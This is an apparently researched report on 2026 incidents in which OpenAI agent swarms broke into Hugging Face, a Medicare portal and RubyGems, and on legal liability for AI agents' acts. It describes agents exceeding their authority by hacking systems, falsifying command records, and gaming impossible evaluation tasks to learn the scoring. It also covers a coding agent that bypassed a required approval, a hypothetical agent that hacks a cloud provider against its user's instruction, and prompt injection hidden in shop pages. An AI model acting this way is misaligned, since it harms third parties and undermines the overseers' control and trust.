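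Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity on its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had used. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know of its agents' role until a week after the event. OpenAI disclosed that role publicly on 21 July.

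The credentials identified the company but not the individual agents. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the internal service, so its use couldn't be traced to a single agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between agents. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

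To check for missing agents, they took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts lacked some activity, often because the agent's working environment had reset, so the records covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent had made one command look like another. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign of larger falsifications but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted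 maliciously and deceptively. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. The broad findings are fairly secure because they draw on thousands of messages as well as the transcripts, but individual anecdotes are less so.

### What caused the July attack

The usual delegation chain explains little here. OpenAI had given the agents evaluation tasks, but many then took assignments from one another without OpenAI's authorisation. One coordinating agent was especially active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

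METR points to the evaluation tasks as a cause. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. This explanation fits the transcripts well, but testing it would require running the same agents with only solvable tasks. METR couldn't do that because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, and nobody else outside OpenAI has done it.

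Removing one agent would probably not have prevented the attack, since others repeated and extended what the first ones found. If any one of the 700 agents could have carried it out alone, each would score 1/700, though this is a simplification because some did much more than others. OpenAI could have stopped all of them by keeping the evaluation switched off after 5 July, so its decision to resume scores 1. Whether OpenAI deserves blame for that decision depends on what its staff knew. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

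OpenAI controlled most of the evidence. It chose the period METR could examine, agreed to the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI cooperated well and that any important removals are noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asks for future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. By mid-August, METR had received most of the transcripts and spoken to nine researchers for its own investigation. Others had less access to the evidence. US congressman Casar (2026) asked OpenAI for its logs on 10 August and complained on 2 September that the company had not released them.

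### Medicare: a breach that only the source noticed

On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, which operates the portal, didn't notice.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while looking for misaligned behaviour by its models. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament describe a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI then waited another 30 days, until 10 September, before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and on 15 September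 they confirmed that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI's own records and admission established that the agent was OpenAI's. The Australian check confirmed that the access was possible, which supports the account but doesn't independently identify the agent. The extent of the agent's access is less certain. OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records, and the government, which was still investigating, said it had found no evidence that it accessed personal information. The government had also not confirmed whether the agent affected three other public bodies. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI's delay and says the investigation will also examine why government systems missed the breach.

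The portal's weakness and the agent's conduct were both "but for" causes, so each scores 1, but that doesn't make Services Australia as blameworthy as OpenAI. The delay did not cause the access, but it made the investigation harder, because 84 days is long enough for an organisation to delete the logs it would need to check OpenAI's account.

### RubyGems: an attribution from circumstantial evidence

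RubyGems distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May, the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious new packages there, according to its account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first uploads to 5 May and counts more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. Mend reports tens of thousands, so the size of the attack is unclear. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days. The problem was obvious at once, but nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI at the time.

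Four months later, the nonprofit Nightingale Collective did so by comparing the packages with another case. It had recently shown that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists the evidence:

- Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or gave it as their author.
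- The code appeared to be the work of an AI model.
- The agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.
- They had retrieved files by the same methods.

The first two points are weak, since anyone can type "oai" and many companies' models write code. The shared files and methods are much stronger evidence, because the wiki case became public only in September and an impostor in May would have had trouble imitating it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds the similarity to the wiki case the most convincing evidence. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, for what it called benign tasks. Without that confirmation, the evidence would have been strong but circumstantial.

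On 12 May, the agents also tried to steal keys that let users publish packages, and the confirmation didn't settle whether the attempt worked. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the attack. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that the company had never told them. Willison thinks either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The Medicare case makes the first more plausible, since OpenAI took 54 days to find that breach. But OpenAI then knew about the breach for a month before telling the organisation concerned.

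## When an agent's act binds the person who instructed it

Unlike the attacks on RubyGems and Medicare, which were break-ins and involved no agreement, the laptop order is a purchase, so the finance department first has to know whether the office agreed to buy the service plans. If the office did agree, it owes Supplier A the €870 even though nobody there wanted the plans. Whether the agent's provider or anyone else should then compensate the office is a separate question.

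### Three ways to bind a principal

The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by legal experts. A legal analysis on Mondaq applies the Restatement's three main tests to AI agents.

An agent has actual authority when the principal has communicated, expressly or by implication, that it may act. The manager expressly authorised the purchase of three laptops and didn't mention service plans. Implied authority can come from the nature of the task or from earlier dealings. Laptops ordered online have to be delivered, so the agent probably had implied authority to pay for delivery. A service plan is optional, so the task itself probably didn't imply authority to buy one. Earlier dealings might have, if the agent had added plans to the last ten orders and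 the manager had allowed them all.

Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. The office opened an account with Supplier A and let its agent order through it, and many shops sell service plans with laptops. Supplier A could therefore reasonably assume that the agent was allowed to buy the plans. Apparent authority is the office's biggest difficulty, because it can bind the office to an order the manager never authorised.

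Limits that the supplier can't see give the office little protection. The line "other_items: none" would have settled what the agent was actually authorized to buy, but if a faulty gateway had let the order through, Supplier A could still have relied on the agent's apparent authority. The office therefore has a legal reason to tell the supplier, for instance in a signed mandate, that the agent may buy only laptops.

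Under the third test, ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. The office didn't ratify the plans by leaving them in place for two months, because it didn't know about them. Once the finance department finds out, it should object quickly, and nobody should claim a repair under a plan. Supplier A might argue that the office accepted each order as a whole by keeping the laptop. The office could reply that it had authorised the laptops from the start, so it only had to accept or reject the plans.

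### A legal agent or a tool

Software can't be an agent in the full legal sense. Under the Restatement, an agent must consent to the relationship, and a program can't consent, appear in court or pay damages. Mondaq expects courts to ask instead whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised its actions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a supplier of AI tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the tools. But Workday is a company that can appear in court and pay damages, so the case doesn't make software a defendant.

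A human agent owes the principal four main duties: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents fit these duties poorly, because each duty assumes that the agent can use judgement and has its own reasons to behave well. Fear of losing a job or money helps to keep a human buyer from taking a supplier's bribes. An AI agent has no job or money to lose, and planted text can turn it towards a supplier's interests as effectively as a bribe. The paper calls this third-party capture.

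Researchers have found similar problems with the duties of disclosure, care and obedience. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names when they were still in its session. Another showed a lack of care by resetting an entire mail server to delete a single email. Courts judge a human broker's care by the standards of the profession, but AI agents have no profession to set such standards. Obedience requires an agent to know who is giving the orders, and in one case someone gained administrator access just by using a false display name. Besides the user, the companies that train the model, host it and build software around it also shape the agent's behaviour.

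This is a good reason not to trust an AI agent as one might trust a lawyer, but it is a weaker objection to using agency law to decide whether a contract binds the principal. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed, and ratification depends on what the principal did afterwards. Neither requires the agent to have motives. Actual authority is harder to apply because it depends partly on how the agent reasonably understood its instructions, but a court could ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood them. Courts can therefore use the tests of authority without assuming that software owes anyone loyalty.

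They could also treat the agent as a tool, like a fax machine, which would make the order the office's own act. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Amazon v. Perplexity* when it treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The choice matters most when an agent acts without authority. A principal can sometimes avoid being bound by an order that a human agent had no authority to place, but someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Treating agents as tools therefore makes matters simpler for suppliers but leaves the office with more of the risk.

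### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to answer for what its software says. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how a traveller, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about the airline's discount for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and Air Canada refused to pay.

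Moffatt took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. In 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. It reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. It therefore compensated Moffatt for being misled rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a contract. Decisions of a small claims tribunal don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada chose the chatbot and could correct it, and Moffatt had no way to know that its answer was wrong.

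The office would probably fail, as Air Canada did, if it argued that the sub-agent had ordered the plans, not the office. The same reasoning could help the office if Supplier A's chatbot had told the sub-agent that the plans were refundable, because Supplier A would have trouble disowning the answer. But Moffatt read the false statement and relied on it himself. It is less clear whether a company can rely on a statement that only its software has read.

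### Electronic agents in US law

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, treats software as a tool. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts independently, without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

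A contract normally requires the parties to intend to make it. According to the Act's official comments, when machines make the contract, the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Suppose a car maker's computer orders parts whenever stock falls below a set level. The company formed its intention when it set up the system, so nobody has to think about each order.

That explanation is less convincing for the service plans, because nobody at the office set a rule for buying them. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. If courts accepted this broadly, users would benefit from giving vague instructions, since they could keep the good purchases and disown the bad ones. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience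 and might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

If the law of one of these states governed the laptop purchase, the office couldn't escape merely because no person had approved the plans. It would have to look for a rule about mistakes. Section 10 contains three for changes and errors that occur when one party sends something to the other:

1. If the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the error.
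2. A person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return or destroy whatever they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and other law apply, including the general law of mistake.

The first rule probably wouldn't help, even if Supplier A had broken a promise to query any order with extra items. The order reached Supplier A exactly as the sub-agent sent it, so there was probably no error in the sense of section 10. The second rule covers only errors by individuals, and the official comments exclude errors by an electronic agent. Oddly, the manager might have had a better chance of cancelling if she had visited the shop herself and clicked on a service plan by accident.

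The remaining option is the general law of mistake. In the United States, a party that alone was mistaken can sometimes cancel the contract if it didn't bear the risk of that mistake and the other side caused it or had reason to know of it. If a stranger planted the text in a buying guide, Supplier A didn't cause the mistake, and three ordinary-looking orders gave it no reason to suspect one, so the office would probably have to pay for the plans.

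### Quoine v. B2C2

Establishing what the other side knew is harder when that side also used software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. Because of a glitch, the algorithm made trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake so obvious that B2C2 shouldn't be allowed to profit from it.

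In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of B2C2's algorithm had known, because a program has no knowledge of its own. The court did not find that he had known of the mistake, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The Business Times points out that this approach worked because the algorithm did exactly what he had programmed it to do. His decisions determined the price it would quote in each situation, so a court could sensibly ask what he had in mind when he made them.

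It isn't clear who the programmer of an AI agent is. One company trained the model, another may have written the software around it, and the office manager typed the instruction. Probably none of them thought about service plans. If no programmer foresaw an act, a court that asks what the programmer knew about it will always find that they knew nothing.

That answer favours whoever profits from the mistake. Suppose Supplier A uses its own AI agent to sell more service plans, and the agent, without being told to, writes the text that misleads the office's sub-agent. No person at Supplier A knows about it. On a strict reading of *Quoine*, Supplier A didn't know the office was mistaken and could keep the €870. It would be fairer to ask what Supplier A should have known, given how it set up its sales agent and what it could see of the results.

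### The United Nations model law

The UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 and published it with a guide the next year (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers AI systems and older software, and treats both as tools without a will of their own.

Article 7 determines whose act an automated act is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act can help identify that person. The user doesn't need to know what the system did at each step, and an unexpected result is not enough to deny attribution. Here "attribution" means only linking an act to a person instead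 of to the software. Under Article 7, the three orders would count as the office's acts.

Article 8 then offers a way out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an automated act if two conditions are met:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it.

The guide confirms that the article covers interference by third parties, so it could apply to prompt injection. Whether the service plans meet the first condition is debatable. The office may well not have expected them, but it could have known that planted text sometimes misleads agents. "The act" probably means buying unrequested plans rather than making a mistake of any kind, because otherwise a company that read its agent's safety warnings would lose protection that one that ignored them would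 keep.

The office's case fails on the second condition if a stranger planted the text and the orders looked normal. The condition might be met if Supplier A had seen a warning sign. Suppose 5% of its laptop customers usually buy a service plan, but since Monday 80% of the orders from AI agents have included one. Supplier A should then suspect that something is misleading the agents, even if it doesn't know what.

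UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because some countries may prefer their existing rules on mistake. While drafting the model law, it also considered a rule for determining what a party that uses software knows or intends. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it to use. UNCITRAL left the rule out, so judges must decide how far to follow *Quoine*.

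### If the shop planted the instruction

If Supplier A's staff planted the text to sell more plans, the office's position is much stronger. Supplier A's own text would have led the agent to order the plans, so Supplier A couldn't reasonably believe that the office had authorised them, and apparent authority would fail. Supplier A would also have caused the mistake and known about it, so the office could probably cancel the plans under the general law of mistake. Planting hidden instructions for a customer's software might even count as fraud.

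Under Article 8, Supplier A might still argue that the office should have expected such tricks. It would be perverse to let a supplier defend itself by arguing that its own deception was foreseeable. The article leaves other rules in place, so the office could still rely on the law of fraud.

The office would have to prove who planted the text. Finding it on Supplier A's offer page wouldn't be enough, because a customer could have put it in a review or an advertiser in a banner. If it was in a buying guide, the office would have to find out who published the guide and whether Supplier A paid for it. The agent's saved copies of the pages probably wouldn't show who wrote the text.

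Deception also differs from ordinary selling. Shops may recommend service plans, and a visible sentence such as "Most customers add a service plan" doesn't become fraud merely because an AI agent reads it. A command hidden in white text on a white background is different, because it is meant for the software and the customer can't see it. Pages written to appeal to agents, but with nothing hidden or false, fall between these two cases. An office whose agent is easily persuaded by such pages will probably be bound by the agent's purchases.

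### Consumers and business contracts

A private person whose agent makes the same purchase is likely to have more protection. EU law already lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* propose further protection for people who buy through AI agents, called "digital assistants" in the document. The institute proposes legal reforms but can't make law.

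The rules cover both the contract through which a consumer gets the assistant and the purchases she makes with it. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the assistant's supplier must let the consumer confirm purchases, object to them, or opt out entirely. Other provisions deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn her if it learns of a problematic trading partner, which would seem to include a shop known to plant instructions for agents. Article 22 limits when the assistant's acts count as the consumer's own.

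The office is buying for its business, so these rules wouldn't apply. It could instead settle the question in its contract with Supplier A. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not approved, offers terms that two companies could adopt. It gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome", which lead to different results for the service plans.

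| An outcome is unexpected if | Would the service plans count? |
|---|---|
| It falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract between the companies | Yes, if the contract says that agents may order only laptops |
| The parties could not reasonably expect it, given the system and its purpose | Open to argument, since planted text is a known risk |
| It departs from the limits or objectives that the user set in line with the contract | Clearly, if the office set "other_items: none"; less clearly if it set only the manager's caps |

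The first definition gives both companies the most certainty, because they can read the limits in advance. The third protects an office that writes careful rules, but Supplier A may not want to depend on settings it can't see. To address this, the draft lets the parties write the limits into their contract and requires each to configure its software to match.

The office could also propose a simpler term, under which an order for anything except a laptop doesn't bind it until the manager confirms. A large customer might get Supplier A to agree, but an office buying three laptops will more likely have to accept the shop's standard terms, which may make every order placed through the office's account binding. Article 8 wouldn't help the office then, because it applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise.

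## Who is liable when an agent's act does harm

The office and Supplier A could have agreed in advance who would pay for a mistaken order, but people who never dealt with an agent cannot do this before it harms them. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists that the Singapore government agency convened, examines a hypothetical case in which an agent harms such people.

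Alice uses an AI agent, made by Company Y, that operates a computer through its screen. Her name, phone number and card details are in a document on the servers of Company Z, a cloud provider. She has told the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details.

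The hack causes Z further downtime and makes other people's documents public. Thieves then use the leaked data to steal from some of those people. In its written reasoning, the agent had labeled the hack a high-impact action, but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. Z and the people whose documents were leaked want compensation from Alice, Company Y, the model's developer, or the maker of the agent's browser tool.

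### Negligence

Negligence is the usual claim against someone whose carelessness causes harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused a loss that was not too remote.

The duty is already hard to establish. In Singapore law, it depends partly on how close and direct the relationship between the two sides was, and Company Y may never have heard of Z. IMDA's working group feared that a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that companies with more control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, the only kind Z and the strangers have suffered.

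To prove carelessness, the claimants need to identify something the defendant should have done differently. IMDA starts from what each party controls.

| Party | What it could have done | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses | Training data, safety tests |
| Toolmaker | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool's code and records |
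| Company Y | Test whether the agent breaks rules; add approval steps and other safeguards | Design, test results, logs |
| Alice | Give clear limits; watch the agent work | Her instructions |
| Z | Protect its servers against agents | Server logs |

Alice has a good defence. The working group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had told the agent to ask first. Expecting her to stay awake and watch it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The toolmaker's product worked as designed, so a claim against the toolmaker would have to identify a more specific failure.

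That leaves the model developer and Company Y, which hold most of the evidence against them. The strangers can prove what thieves stole, but not which missing safeguard led to the hack. The cause could be the model's training, Company Y's design, Alice's wording or a combination. Some members of the working group thought claimants would find it almost impossible to pinpoint the fault. Others expected courts to manage, as they have with other complex technology. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that the agent disregarded her instruction, but such reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

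An autonomous act also makes it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable. Claimants generally have to show that the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss, so it may be liable even if the agent causes the loss by stealing from other accounts. In the class-booking case, Company Y could argue that hacking and identity theft are far removed from the risks of an assistant for daily errands.

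That argument was more plausible when IMDA published its paper in May 2026 than after the July attack on Hugging Face. The working group had heard of a coding agent that needed a manager's approval to release its code and, when the manager was off work, found a way to release it without approval. Developers now have good reason to expect that some agents will work around an obstacle when nobody is available to help. But if a court finds that everyone took reasonable care, the strangers can't recover their losses under negligence law.

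### Vicarious liability and *Mobley v. Workday*

Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful act even if the employer was not careless. The claimant has to prove that the employee committed a legal wrong, that the defendant was the employer, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. The employer usually holds the contract, the instructions and the work records.

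Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that this reasoning suits AI agents. A principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it, so giving the agent more autonomy should increase the principal's exposure to liability. If a company gives an agent a broad mandate, many acts that serve it will count as part of the job. In the class-booking case, the agent hacked Z to finish its task, much as an overeager human assistant might break a rule for an employer's benefit.

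However, software can't legally commit a wrong or be an employee. A court would have to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it, and then choose between Alice, who set the task, and Company Y, which had more control over how the agent worked. Treating Alice as an employer because she wanted to book a class seems harsh. The office would be a more natural defendant if its laptop agent hacked a supplier, because the agent would have been working for the office's business.

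Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) argues that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. That is a good answer to a company that wants to disown a contract its agent made, but it goes too far for accidents. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail is also using a tool, but usually isn't negligent.

The law of agency can also make an AI supplier liable for its customers' decisions. US employment discrimination laws can apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer. In 2024, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* let discrimination claims against Workday proceed because employers had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to the company.

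The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it relied on the wording of particular employment laws. It shows that suppliers can face legal claims over their customers' decisions, but it would do little for Z or the strangers, who have no discrimination claim.

### Product liability

Product liability concerns the safety of a product rather than the conduct of its user. A claimant generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, the claimant might argue that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence about alternative designs and tests.

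In the hacking case, a strong candidate for a safer design is one that blocks access to any account or server Alice hadn't approved. Company Y warned users that its agent may take unexpected actions, but the warning was too broad to tell Alice how to prevent a break-in. Autonomy complicates the argument about defects because the agent's behavior depends on its task and what it reads. One harmful act doesn't prove that a safer design existed.

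US courts long treated software as information or a service, which made strict product liability largely unavailable, but Gervais and Nay find that this is changing. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let several claims, including product liability claims, proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. The court did not rule on the merits of those claims at that stage, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

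### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover earlier products. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

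The directive eases this burden in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Second, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
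- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. For especially complex products, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that each point to be presumed is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove, despite any disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

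These rules address the main practical problem with negligence, but they would hardly help in the class-booking case. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Z can't claim because it is a company. The directive also doesn't cover financial loss from a leak, so the strangers couldn't use it to recover the stolen money. If the agent had deleted their family photos instead, they might have a claim for the cost of recovering them.

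The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with the financial losses. It would have made fault-based claims easier by creating a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. (Gervais and Nay give early 2024 as the date.) Fault-based claims over agents therefore still depend mainly on national law.

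### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes a defence without creating a new claim. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a civil case by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to Mondaq's analysis, the law does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were also at fault.

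If California law applied to the hack, Company Y couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose on its own to break in. But it could still argue that it had no reason to foresee a break-in, and it might cite the agent's autonomy as part of the reason. Courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to the forbidden defence. The strangers would still have to prove the rest of their case.

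### Intent in criminal and hacking law

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, generally requires intentional access. The break-in looks like a crime, but nobody fits the definition of the offender. Alice was asleep and had asked only for a class, nobody at Company Y knew about Z's server, and the agent isn't a person a court can convict.

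Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness in the decision to release or use the agent. Someone acts recklessly by consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they don't want the harm to happen. The researchers ran 50 trials in which an agent faced repeated failures, and it never abandoned its objective, even when it gave up trying to carry it out. In their view, more evidence of such persistence makes it harder for developers to claim that they didn't know the risk. Deliberately avoiding tests that would reveal the risk could also count against developers.

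Recklessness alone isn't enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only after intentional access without authorisation. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislators could make it an offence to deploy an AI system in a way that knowingly exposes others to serious, unjustified danger. Prosecutors then wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended a particular hack. A loosely written offence could make ordinary development legally risky, so they want to reserve criminal law for the worst cases.

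Litigation over the 2026 intrusions may test existing law sooner. According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the case and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to stop a product the attorney general calls unacceptably risky.

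### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap in hacking law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- Parts of the CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
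- Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

Alice's liability under the operator rule depends largely on whose recklessness its wording requires. If the agent's recklessness is enough, she could be liable merely because she knowingly ran it. If she must have been reckless herself, her instruction to ask first is a good defence. Hawley's description favours the second reading. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

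The developer rule would be easier to apply to a powerful model, since safety tests often show whether it can hack. Most disputes would then be about which safeguards are reasonable. "Had reason to know" is closer to negligence than to the conscious disregard that recklessness usually requires, so critics could object that the rule threatens prison for mere carelessness. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that participants at an October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

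The bill had not passed by 9 November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue.

Other proposals focus on compensation. Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products for liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House Democrat also published draft legislation on 7 October to make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

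### Five factors for attributing intent

Gervais and Nay want courts to treat some acts by AI systems as intentional for particular legal purposes, without treating the systems as people. They propose five factors, which could apply to the hack as follows:

| Factor | What a court would consider | In the class-booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far the act went beyond human direction | Nobody had suggested hacking |
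| Goal persistence | Whether the system kept pursuing its goal past obstacles | It continued after Z's service went down |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design encouraged people to trust it | Company Y offered it as a personal assistant |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain its behaviour | The written reasoning offers a partial explanation |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was risky or the users vulnerable | An ordinary errand, but with access to card details |

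Gervais and Nay argue that a court could treat software's acts as intentional without effectively making the software a legal person. The court would make that finding only for a specific purpose, such as a negligence claim, and a human or company would still bear the liability. The software would gain no right to own property or to sue. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) similarly defines intent by patterns of behaviour, such as purpose and foresight, rather than by consciousness.

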